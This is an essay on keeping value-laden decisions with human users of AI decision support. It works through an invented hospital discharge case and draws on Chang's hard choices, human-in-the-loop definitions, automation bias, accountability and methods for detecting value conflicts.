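# Keeping ethical decisions with the user of AI decision support

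## Value conflicts, decision support and the human in the loop

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to compare treatments, judges to estimate the chance that an offender will reoffend, and employment offices to choose which job seekers to send on a course. Some of these decisions contain a value conflict, in which each option serves one value better and another worse. For example, the treatment most likely to prolong a patient's life may also make that life hardest to bear. Some AI systems can detect such a conflict and alert the user. Opinions differ on whether the software should then settle the conflict or leave it to the user. If the user is to settle it, the system must be designed to make that possible in practice, which may take more than a button marked "approve".

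Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, separates decision support tools that sharpen a clinician's own perception, such as a monitor that plots vital signs as a line, from tools that take over part of the work, such as a diagnostic program. With a diagnostic program, the clinician's job shifts towards checking its output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs for health professionals are not regulated as medical devices. Such a program may list and even rank options, but its makers must not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgement. A program can therefore influence a decision heavily and still count as support, provided that a person decides.

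### A patient who wants to go home

This case and its figures are invented. A woman of 84 lives alone in a second-floor flat. She broke a wrist in a fall in her kitchen, has spent nine days in hospital and wants to go home. The hospital's decision support system estimates her chance of a serious fall in the next six months, meaning one that brings her back to an emergency department, at 30% if she goes home and 12% if she moves to a care home. The system also flags a conflict between her wishes and her safety. The user is her doctor, who reads the screen and signs the discharge plan. The patient lives with the outcome and may never see the screen.

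Parts of this system already exist. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested a system that combined a machine-learning forecast of falls with recommendations for preventing them (*Evaluation of an approach to clinical decision support for preventing inpatient falls*). Mordiffi, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked on forecasting falls from electronic health records (*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*). Both papers concern falls in hospital. The forecast for the patient's own flat and the flag for a conflict of values are invented.

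This dilemma is common. According to *Shifting the narrative from living at risk to living with risk* (MacLeod, Veillette and colleagues, 2023), most older adults want to stay at home as they age, but staff who plan discharges tend to rank their own judgement of what safety requires above the patient's preferences. The paper presents a decision support tool without AI, a guide with worksheets that takes staff through four steps: identifying what the person is at risk of and who is worried, assessing how serious the risk is, working out what anyone can do about it, and discussing it with the patient and caregivers. The third step is useful because grab rails, a pendant alarm and a daily visit from a carer might lower the invented patient's 30% risk enough that little conflict remains.

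Where a conflict remains, it may be more than one conflict. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024), in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, reviewed 115 studies and found 44 value conflicts, including autonomy against safety. A conflict can lie within one person, as when a patient wants her own kitchen but doesn't want to fall and break a hip in it. It can also lie between people, as when her daughter would accept much less freedom for her mother in order to worry less. People can also disagree about what a value means. The doctor may take "safety" to mean no falls, while the patient takes it to mean being among neighbours she knows. A flag that sets "her wishes" against "her safety" obscures these differences, since she also wishes to be safe.

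### What a forecast leaves open

The doctor faces a factual question and a value question. How likely is a fall? How much risk is her freedom worth?

On the factual question, Heslin, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Falls in Older Adults Are Associated with Mortality and Hospitalization*, looked at 89,061 older adults whom emergency departments had sent home after a fall in 2022. Within six months, 13,389 of them (15%) had returned with another fall. Here, "raised risk" means the invented patient's 30%, which is twice that rate.

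Even a correct forecast does not answer the value question. Suppose, for simplicity, that one scale can measure both how much better six months at home would be for her than six months in a care home, apart from falls (*h*), and how bad a serious fall would be (*f*). Going home raises the chance of a serious fall by 18 percentage points, so it is the better choice if *h* is greater than 0.18 × *f*. If she regards a serious fall as five times as bad as being at home is good, the expected harm is 0.9 times the benefit and she should go home. If she regards it as six times as bad, the expected harm is 1.08 times the benefit and the care home is the better choice. The 0.18 comes from the forecast, but the five or six depends on her values and is not in her medical record. A better model might correct 0.18 to 0.15, which could change the answer in a close case, but two patients with identical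 forecasts could still make different choices without either of them getting a fact wrong.

The single scale is open to doubt. Some philosophers hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can reduce them to a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives liberty and equality as an example. If freedom and bodily safety are also incommensurable, there is no ratio of five or six for the patient to find by introspection, and the value question is harder than it looks from the arithmetic.

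In real software the two questions also overlap, because people make value choices when they build the forecast. Heslin and colleagues report, beside their own 15%, that roughly half of older adults who fall have a second fall within six months. The groups differ slightly, but much of the gap presumably arises because the higher figure counts every fall and the lower one counts only falls that end in an emergency department. Someone has to choose which figure the software shows and how high a risk must be before the system flags it. A hospital that flags patients at 20% is being more protective than one that flags them at 40%.

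Rankings reflect value judgements in the same way. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by disease-free survival, though not every patient puts length of life first. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) uses that system to argue that fixed and hidden value judgements in software could return medicine to doctors deciding for their patients. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School presented clinicians with a case in which an AI's clinical judgement changed with the frame of reference, although the patient and the facts stayed the same (Harvard Magazine, *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, 2025).

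### In the loop and on the loop

The common safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition of the phrase, under which human input stays in the process "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) say more precisely that a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs by itself and the person can stop it, change it or override its result.

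Suppose the hospital's system drafts a patient's transfer to a care home. If the transfer cannot go ahead until the doctor signs it, the doctor is in the loop. If the system books the place at five o'clock unless the doctor objects, the doctor is on the loop. When an emergency keeps the doctor busy until six, the second arrangement gives the patient a place the doctor has not approved, while the first leaves the transfer waiting for a signature. Baum and Laux are right that replacing approval with a veto changes the person's role in kind, although a well-known scale of automation puts the two on adjacent levels, as though the machine merely gained slightly more authority.

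The term "human in the loop" has no settled meaning. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves it for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and prefers "AI in the loop" where a person remains the main decision-maker. The discharge system would then be "AI in the loop". Baum and Laux's definition is more useful here because it depends on what happens when the person does nothing. Under their definition, the doctor who must sign is a human in the loop.

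Being able to approve or block a system's recommendation does not amount to deciding, though. A doctor who signs every plan unread is still in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that such a doctor oversees anything. They also ask where the person's judgement comes from. The person has the same causal role whether or not that judgement is independent. A judge who weighs a risk score against the file and the hearing could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by other means. A clinician who has worked with a warning system for years may have come to see danger the way the system does, and then has less of an independent view to check it with.

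People other than the one reviewing the recommendation also influence the outcome. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the practical decision-maker, who makes the final decision in each case, from the strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm and the goals it should serve. Their running example is an employment service, where a caseworker reviews recommendations about individual job seekers while someone higher up wants lower unemployment. In the discharge case, the strategic decision-maker might be a hospital board that bought the system to reduce readmissions. The doctor may not share that aim, or may not know that it shaped the recommendation. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that adding a human does not by itself make a system ethical.

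### Where the user can lose the decision

The doctor's signature on the discharge plan proves that the doctor approved it, but not who resolved the conflict between the patient's freedom and her safety. The doctor can lose control of that decision at five points, and the patient is then likely to lose her influence over it too.

**The system does not find the conflict.** If nobody recorded that the patient wants to go home, the system has a fall score but nothing to weigh against it, and the doctor sees a safety problem with an obvious remedy. This failure is realistic, since current risk assessments often leave out the patient's preferences, her tolerance for risk and how much a risky activity matters to her, according to MacLeod and colleagues. Nystrom attributes such omissions to programs' reliance on words, numbers and categories, which often fail to capture emotion and intuition. Language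 models can now read a nurse's free-text notes, but this helps only if someone wrote the patient's wish down.

**The system describes the conflict one-sidedly.** The screen might show "30% risk of serious fall; patient declines placement". That is accurate, but it leaves out her 70% chance of six months without a serious fall and the care home's own 12% risk. Staying in hospital is risky too, and Hyslop (2022), in *Should older people ever be discharged from hospital at night?*, considers that risk alongside safety and personal preference. MacLeod and colleagues observe that professionals tend to think of risk as physical harm, though taking risks can also bring resilience and a better quality of life. A system that presents risk the same way will reinforce this habit in every doctor who reads the screen.

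**The user misunderstands the output.** The doctor might read the 30% as the chance of any stumble, or the flag as a doubt about the patient's mental capacity. It would be more serious to mistake "care home recommended" for a medical finding, when the recommendation depends on how someone weighed safety against freedom.

**The user settles it by deference.** The doctor has understood everything but, at the end of a long shift, agrees to the care home because the system recommends it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The FDA's guidance divides the resulting errors into commission, which is following incorrect advice, and omission, which is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Value conflicts don't fit this scheme well. Records can eventually show whether a forecast was well calibrated, but the care home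 may have been a defensible choice, and the problem is that neither the doctor nor the patient made it.

**The user cannot act on the decision.** A doctor and patient may agree that she should go home, then find that the evening carer she needs isn't available. *One Chance to Get it Right*, a study of moves from acute hospitals to care homes, quotes a daughter who said the care home was "basically your only option", because nobody provided the near-constant help her mother would have needed at home. Some older people in the study were offered a proposal with no workable alternative, then encouraged to treat the decision as their own. An override button does not help a patient in that position. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of a similar problem for people who oversee AI systems, who can end up responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent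 it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer, which overlap with these points: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing what one needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. A missing carer removes causal power, and hiding a conflict or presenting it with a slant removes epistemic access. Deference is harder to match to a condition, since a conscientious doctor with the right information and full authority can still defer to the system.

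## Why the ethical decision should stay with the user

If the hospital's software recommended the right destination more often than its doctors chose it, patients might do well under doctors who deferred to it. Philosophers have offered at least five reasons why the doctors should still decide. Some are objections to the AI giving a verdict, meaning a statement of which option is right. Others are objections only to deference, where the user adopts the verdict without judging the matter.

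### Hard choices

Ruth Chang, who holds the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford, gives "hard choice" a narrow meaning. In *Hard Choices* (2017) she describes a choice in which one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. One of her examples is a dessert. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and judges that neither is tastier. To find out whether they are equally tasty, Chang adds whipped cream to the pie. The pie is now better than it was, so if it had been exactly as good as the sorbet, it should now beat the sorbet. But the person may taste both again and still find neither better. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument:

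1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, whatever is better than A would also be better than B. By 2 and 3, A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
5. A is therefore neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

In the discharge case, the flat and the care home are equally good on a single scale if the patient regards a serious fall as about 5.6 times as bad as six months at home is good. Suppose she finds neither option better, and the care home then cuts its risk of a serious fall from 12% to 10%. If the options had been equal, this change would make the care home better, so if she still finds neither better, they were not equal.

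Perhaps she doesn't know her own values precisely, so 5.6 lies in the middle of a wide range and a small change in risk makes no difference. Some philosophers think all hard choices are hard because of this kind of ignorance. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) rejects that view and describes it as a minority position. Chang replies that people have authority over which dessert tastes better to them right now, so they are not missing a fact. If the improvement to a dessert is too small to notice, one can add more cream. Her reply works well for desserts but is weaker for a patient who has never lived in a care home, because a two-week trial stay might teach her something that settles the matter.

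Chang also denies that a missing common unit makes choices hard. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet nobody hesitates between them. She argues that the options in a hard choice can still be compared, since people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of them. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. Such options are typically very different in kind but similar in overall value.

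When options are on a par, the reasons a person already has do not settle the choice. Chang thinks the person can then create a new reason by committing, which means putting herself behind some feature of one option. The patient might commit to a life among neighbours she knows, and so acquire a reason to go home that she did not have before. According to Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang told an Oxford audience in 2025 that machines can predict how people would commit but cannot do it for them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise argue that robots lack the power to create such reasons. The case for leaving the decision to a person then has three premises:

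1. Some value conflicts are choices between options that are on a par.
2. Between such options, only a commitment can give a person more reason to take one than the other.
3. A machine cannot make a person's commitment.

A machine therefore cannot settle these conflicts as a committed person can, and a system that ranks the options misdescribes them.

Chang thinks a person can also rationally drift instead of committing, by taking an option because it is the easiest or will please their parents. A patient who goes to the care home because the software recommended it has drifted. Chang's theory gives grounds for regretting what the patient gave up, but not for calling her irrational. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang calls drifting "a shame" and compares AI to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none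 of these choices is bad, the child becomes the person the parents had in mind.

In *Human in the Loop!* Chang holds that the way the options compare never makes it permissible to settle a hard choice by a coin flip. This is in tension with her tolerance of drifting, since the drifter's option is no better than the other one either. She would presumably answer that a drifter still chooses, whereas someone who flips a coin treats the options as interchangeable. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate for a light choice, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but that it seems unfitting for the student in Sartre's story, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. The patient's choice is much closer to the student's than to the choice of a holiday.

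Chang would let machines make choices for people, provided that they recognise the hard ones and bring a human in for those. She does not want to limit AI to being a "mere aid" to human decisions. She doubts that any government could enforce such a limit worldwide, and she points out that algorithms already choose people's news and decide who qualifies for a mortgage. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her one-year project to build simplified models that bring humans into hard choices. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most, shaping both the outcome and the algorithm.

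Her argument therefore reserves fewer decisions for people than it first seems to. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* likewise argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values in it, not on how much is at stake. If the patient had only a faint wish to go home and an 80% risk of a serious fall there, the options would not be on a par. The stakes would be higher than before, but Chang's theory would still allow the software to recommend the care home.

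### Reasoning with the patient

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a paper on machine-learning decision aids in medicine, criticizes ethical guidelines for telling doctors to weigh principles against one another without explaining how. It draws an alternative from the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill, who thinks that good judgement integrates principles by working out what each demands in light of the others, much as one solves an equation given enough constraints. In the discharge case, the doctor would ask what "safe enough" means for a woman who wants to cook in her own kitchen, and what "free" means if she is too afraid of falling to use it. These questions would replace the question of how many percentage points of risk her freedom is worth.

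The argument is that to resolve a conflict well, someone has to work out what the principles demand in the particular situation. That requires listening to the people involved and giving them reasons they can dispute. The doctor and patient must therefore reason together, and the doctor cannot replace this by merely passing on a recommendation.

The paper calls this co-reasoning and describes patients, in Kant's phrase, as "fellow workers". Co-reasoning requires the doctor to do more than record what the patient prefers, because patients also make claims that may be true. If the woman explains that she fell while standing on a chair to reach a shelf, she has given the doctor evidence about the 30% forecast. The paper warns doctors against ignoring such evidence. Some programs predict which patients will misuse opioids, and a doctor who believes the score over the patient may withhold pain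 relief that the patient needs.

Co-reasoning might also protect doctors from automation bias, since a patient who asks "why?" makes the doctor find a justification other than the software's output. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper reports that attempts to make users more accountable have had little success against automation bias, which is some reason to doubt that accountability to a patient would work better. The paper responds that conversation exerts a different and more dynamic kind of pressure. That may be true when patients ask questions, but many frail patients in hospital won't ask any.

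The paper answers other objections with mixed success. It responds to the charge that co-reasoning is too ambitious by saying that some medical practice already works this way. It accepts that the idea is vague about what hospitals should do, and explains that the details must vary with the patient and the treatment. It also concedes that some conflicts will remain after everyone has reasoned in good faith. Co-reasoning alone does not determine who has the last word in those cases. The argument does not exclude AI from the conversation. A language model can answer a doctor's questions and respond to objections, so it might contribute to the reasoning, though it could not speak for the patient.

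### Taking someone's word for it

The doctor can rely on the fall forecast without knowing how the software calculates it. Relying on the software's word that it would be wrong to send the patient home seems different. Philosophers call this trusting moral testimony, and Alison Hills is its best-known critic. She distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong, which includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to similar cases. Her case against moral testimony can be put in two premises and a conclusion:

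1. To act well, a person must do the right thing and also grasp the reasons that make it right.
2. A person who accepts a moral verdict purely on trust does not grasp those reasons.
3. A person who acts on such a verdict therefore falls short, even when the verdict is correct.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, report two further objections to moral deference: people need to be able to justify their actions to others, and they ought to develop a virtuous character. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that doing the right thing also matters. When there is no time to think, or when someone has good reason to trust an adviser, deferring can be wise, and the decision to defer can itself be autonomous. They add that a person who cares only about increasing their own moral understanding is also at fault.

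When a doctor makes an ethical decision for a patient, the doctor gains moral understanding by working through the conflict, while the patient bears the harm if the doctor gets it wrong. But the doctor's understanding also helps the patient. A doctor who knows why the care home seemed right will notice when that reason no longer applies, for instance because the patient's sister has offered to move in. A doctor who took the AI's verdict on trust may not see that the sister's offer changes anything.

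This argument still allows the software to give advice. If the software's advice comes with reasons, and the doctor follows the reasoning, checks it against the patient's situation and agrees, then the doctor understands the decision, even if the software suggested it first.

### Someone who can answer for it

Suppose the patient moves to the care home, stops eating, and asks who sent her there and why. She is owed an answer. On this argument, only someone who can give reasons for a decision about another person's life, and be held accountable for it, should make it. Software cannot be held accountable, so a person should decide.

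*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* borrows the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between being answerable, as someone who can respond to reasons, and being accountable, as someone who may face sanctions. Language models can produce reasons whenever a user asks, although those reasons may not be what led to the output. The argument against leaving the decision to software therefore rests mainly on accountability. A doctor who defers to the software is still accountable for the decision they sign, but if they can tell the patient only that the system recommended the care home, they haven't given the patient a reason for it.

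John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no person can fairly be held responsible, and most writers want to close such gaps. Danaher argues that some choices are tragic, because every option does a serious wrong or loses something of great value, and that a machine could relieve people of the burden of making them. This has some appeal for a son who must decide whether doctors should stop treating his unconscious mother. It has less in the discharge case, where the relief would go to the doctor and the patient would lose the person she could complain to.

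A simpler difficulty is that a minister can answer for decisions that civil servants made, and a hospital board could similarly answer for its software. The argument therefore shows only that some person or institution must answer for the decision. To show that it must be the user, one has to add that whoever answers to the patient should have looked at her case, which a board will rarely have done.

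### Losing the knack

The argument from skill is that people should keep making moral judgements because their ability to do so will fade if they leave them to AI. They will then be unable to tell when the AI is wrong or when their own practices need to change. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, writes of "moral muscles" that waste away without exercise. She accepts that people are "lazy normative animals" who need authorities to simplify their reasoning, but she worries that computers could do so much of that reasoning for them that they could no longer question how their society lives. She concludes that decision support systems should regularly jolt their users out of moral torpor.

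The evidence comes from skills other than ethical decision-making. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects studies in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and their own tasks as they relied more on AI, and doctors lost confidence in their ability to diagnose. In another study, an AI tool helped students write better feedback on one another's work. When the researchers removed the tool, the feedback became shorter and more generic. This shows that the students depended on the tool, but the researchers did not follow them for long enough to show a lasting loss of skill.

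None of these studies measured moral judgement. Rodríguez-López and Rueda dismiss the worry that advice will turn people into "moral cripples" because no data support it, and they suggest that people might learn from a moral expert. The lack of data is a reason to doubt that advice weakens moral judgement, but not evidence that the skill is safe. Doctors might keep it because they face moral questions every day, at home as well as at work. But a junior doctor who has never settled a discharge conflict without a recommendation may not acquire it.

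Even a proven loss of skill may not matter. Calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, and few people mind. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who codes less well alone but better with AI may have lost nothing important. They consider it much more serious to lose control over one's values, because people who adopt the software's priorities without noticing can no longer tell whether the software is serving them. A doctor would be in that position if her idea of an acceptable risk had drifted towards the hospital's threshold.

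### The case for the machine

One argument for giving AI a larger role is that human decisions are flawed. MacLeod and colleagues reported that staff who plan discharges tend to put their own view of safety above the patient's wishes. A tired doctor may send home on Monday a patient whom the same doctor would have kept in on Friday. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that relatives, too, frequently misjudge what a patient who cannot speak would want. Software can apply one standard to every patient every day, and a hospital that finds a bias in it can correct that bias everywhere at once.

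People who know their judgement is unreliable seek advice. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) considers someone who uses AI to become more moral by the standard of their own values. Such a person gets help from the AI without handing over their values to it.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda go further and argue that an AI could be a moral expert. They define a moral expert modestly, as one who knows what people ought to do or can at least help them see what they have good moral reasons to do. They answer four objections. The first is that ethics has no objective truths to be expert about. They reply that film critics and economists can be experts although much of their work depends on value judgements. The second is that moral philosophers disagree, to which they reply that philosophers with different theories often reach the same conclusion,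 and that a patient whose doctors disagree asks for another opinion. The third is that everyone is already a moral expert, to which they reply that some people have more moral expertise than others. The fourth is that adults should run their own moral lives. They reply that a patient who consults a doctor does not give up autonomy.

Their defence of the artificial moral expert still leaves the decision with the user. They favour a Socratic assistant, a proposed chatbot that would question users and leave the verdict to them. They object to rival designs in which the user passively receives a verdict, and they call uncritical deference undesirable even towards the best system.

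A bolder opponent would drop that restriction and argue that if the software's verdicts were right more often than the doctor's, patients would be better off with a doctor who deferred to it. It would be hard to show that the software is right more often, because a hospital can test a fall forecast by counting falls but has no comparable count of correct ethical decisions. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest judging experts by how often they answer moral questions correctly, or by how well life goes for people who take their advice. That might work for clear cases, but when two options are on a par, there is no correct ranking to compare an answer with.

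Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, found the same gap in medicine. Researchers there have not agreed how to measure the quality of ethics advice, even when humans give it. Their systematic review collected the reasons for and against AI from 24 articles and 20 commentaries, only one of which was based on empirical research. Patient autonomy came up most often, on both sides. Supporters hoped that AI would predict the wishes of incapacitated patients more accurately than relatives do, ease the strain on those relatives, and bring ethics support to small hospitals that have none. Critics feared that it would reduce deliberation to statistical correlations, reproduce existing biases, and stop clinicians from developing the ethical sensitivity that comes from difficult cases.

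The review is a good inventory of arguments, but it cannot show which side is right. Benzinger and colleagues searched in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and the publications discussed only five tools. Most of the reasons concerned the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed program to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose, and METHAD, a prototype that rates a treatment from zero (against) to one (in favour). METHAD was the only one of the five that anyone had built. The publications contained almost nothing about how people would interact with such tools, so they barely covered deference.

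In a 2024 survey, Benzinger and colleagues asked 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine in Germany to imagine a program that predicts what patients who cannot express their will would want. The doctors were hesitant about the program but did not reject it. They viewed it less favourably than human ethics support, in which trained advisers help staff and families with difficult cases. Of the 72 doctors who had no such service, 66 wanted one. When asked to describe the program's opportunities in their own words, 122 doctors mentioned speed and 88 mentioned objectivity or less bias. Among the risks, 146 named dehumanised decisions, 55 named overreliance, especially by inexperienced doctors, and 46 named wrong predictions.

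These answers are weak evidence about AI verdicts, because a program that predicts a patient's wishes estimates a fact about the patient, not what the doctor ought to do. The doctors were also judging only a short description, and men and younger doctors were overrepresented among them.

### How far each argument reaches

All five arguments are compatible with software giving a verdict when one option really is better and the user then judges the matter. The arguments differ in what they rule out and in how well they would hold up if AI improved.

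| Argument | What it excludes | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard choices | Any verdict that ranks options which are on a par | None. A better system would recognise such options and not rank them |
| Reasoning with the patient | Deference that bypasses the patient | Partial weakening. AI could join the discussion but not replace the patient |
| Moral understanding | Deference without a grasp of the reasons | None in principle, though clearer explanations would make understanding easier |
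| Responsibility | Decisions for which nobody answers | Little. Accuracy does not make software accountable |
| Skill | Habitual deference | The most weakening, since users would have fewer errors to catch |

The table omits the most common objection to AI verdicts, which is that today's systems may be bad at ethics. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three ways of giving AI acceptable values: crowdsourcing moral opinions, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow written principles. It concludes that, where reasonable people disagree, none of these gives a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy. Better methods might supply the justification. Legitimacy is harder, because people who lose a moral argument can reasonably ask who gave the winner the right to decide for them,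 whether the winner is a doctor or a perfectly reliable machine.

### The user, the patient or the public

In the discharge case the user is the doctor, and Chang's argument does not favour the doctor over the software. On her theory, a commitment creates reasons for the person who makes it. The decision is about the patient's life, and neither the doctor nor a machine can make a commitment on the patient's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren raise a related doubt about whether designers and users could supply the commitments that robots lack. The arguments from understanding and skill do apply to the user, but they are reasons for the doctor to think about the decision, which the doctor can do even if the decision belongs to someone else.

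If the patient is able to decide, she has the right to settle the conflict between her freedom and her safety. The doctor has to make sure she knows the risks and alternatives, and reason with her about them. Some conflicts remain the doctor's to settle, such as whether to sign a discharge plan when no evening carer is available. Leaving the decision "with the user" therefore means that the user makes sure whoever has the right to settle the conflict gets the chance to do so.

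A patient who cannot decide is still entitled to a decision that reflects her values rather than the doctor's. One doctor in the German survey observed that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and would want full treatment. The doctor meant this as a warning about AI, but a healthy doctor could also misjudge what a disabled patient would want. A good prediction of the patient's wishes would be useful evidence, alongside what her family and friends remember.

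Other conflicts are between the interests of different patients, and no single patient or doctor should settle those. Wang describes a study of how far a donated liver should travel. If hospitals share livers over a wider area, the sickest patients have a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys damage the organs. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, discarded those that another policy beat on every count, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A surgeon who made that choice separately for each liver would treat patients unequally, even if each decision were wise.

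*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea to choices in which several groups have a stake. It treats these hard choices as political matters, in which the parties also compete for the power to resolve them. Lozano (2026) argues in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* that clinical decision support is legitimate only if the people it affects help shape it. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* supports bodies in which patient groups, health workers and administrators deliberate about which systems a hospital should use.

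The discharge software's threshold for flagging a patient is an ethical choice, since a lower threshold puts more old people under pressure to give up their homes. Neither the doctor nor the patient can decide where to set it during a ward round. A body that includes older people could set it in public, and the doctor would need the authority to depart from it when it does not suit the patient.

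## How a system finds a value conflict

Before the doctor or the patient can settle the conflict between freedom and safety, the hospital's software has to find it. The software needs the options, their likely outcomes, and what matters, which someone may have stated as a list of values or a set of rules. It then compares the options and reports a conflict only if each does better than the other on at least one value. The output may just flag the conflict, or it may also name the values and show how far apart the options are.

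Incomplete input produces misleading flags. If the software compares only the flat and the care home, it reports a conflict that a third option, such as the flat with a daily carer, might remove. A conflict may also depend on people's beliefs. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) separates actual conflicts, in which goals clash, from believed conflicts, which come from what one party thinks about the other. The patient's daughter may oppose the flat because she thinks her mother would refuse a carer. If she learned in a phone call that her mother would accept one, the conflict could end.

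### Calculating the threshold

Suppose the software scores both options from 0 to 1 on each value. Going home scores 0.3 higher than the care home on freedom and 0.2 lower on safety. The opposite signs show a conflict. Someone must also set a minimum difference so that trivial gaps don't cause false alarms.

Working out which option is better overall takes one more number. Let *w* be the weight on freedom, between 0 and 1, so that the weight on safety is 1 − *w*. Going home is better if

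0.3*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*) > 0

This simplifies to 0.5*w* > 0.2, or *w* > 0.4. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss: 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. The software can compute this threshold, but the forecast can't determine whether *w* should be 0.3 or 0.6. The user has to choose *w*, and in this case the doctor should ask the patient.

The scores need checking as well. The 0.2 on safety could come from the fall forecast, which puts the two options 18 percentage points apart, but no such forecast supports the 0.3 on freedom. Somebody has to decide what counts as 0 and 1 on freedom, and where life in a care home falls between them. If they put the difference in freedom at 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A patient whose weight on freedom is 0.35 should then go home, whereas the original scores would send her to the care home.

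It would therefore be better to describe the two lives to her and ask whether the extra freedom in one is worth its extra risk of a fall. Asking her to rate the importance of freedom from 0 to 100 is a mistake, because her answer would mean little unless she knew what the software's freedom scale measured.

### When no weight fits

Adding up weighted scores assumes that enough freedom can make up for any loss of safety. It also treats the two values as independent. If the patient is too frightened of falling to use her own kitchen, making the flat safer would also make her freedom there worth more, and the sum leaves that out.

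Hard choices cause a deeper problem because the sum cannot represent options that are on a par. For any weight, either one option scores higher or the two tie, which happens only at *w* = 0.4. If the patient finds neither option better, 0.4 is therefore the only weight that fits her answer. But she may still find neither better after the care home fits new handrails and its lead on safety grows from 0.20 to 0.22, as in Chang's small-improvement argument. The threshold is then 0.22/0.52, or about 0.42, so no single weight fits both of her answers.

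The software could store a range instead, say 0.35 to 0.45, and leave the choice open whenever the threshold falls inside it. This would match her answers, but on Chang's view no weight in the range is the true one.

Engineers have met the same difficulty. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) describe conflicts among human, social and environmental values as often incommensurable, and call for ways to negotiate them without reducing them to one measure of utility. They propose a research agenda but no working method. AIhub describes a simpler approach for self-driving cars, in which designers rank some values and leave others unranked. Safety might always come before comfort, but in some situations neither punctuality nor saving energy takes precedence, and the car can then let its passenger decide. A hospital could likewise leave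 freedom and safety unranked, so that the software has to refer the choice to the doctor.

### Checking written rules against each other

Some systems look for conflicts between rules instead of comparing scores. Lawyers, ethicists and doctors can write rules for machines in a language called SLEEC, short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Each rule requires the machine to do something when a particular event happens, unless an exception applies.

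*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a care robot with two rules. One requires the robot to call the emergency services within five minutes of a smoke alarm. The other forbids the call if a person lying on the floor has not consented to it. Both rules are reasonable, but the robot cannot obey both if the alarm sounds while such a person is on the floor.

To find such cases, the checker translates the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make formulas true together, then looks for a situation in which one rule requires an action and the others block it for the whole time allowed. The output lists the rules, the conflicting clauses and the events that cause the conflict.

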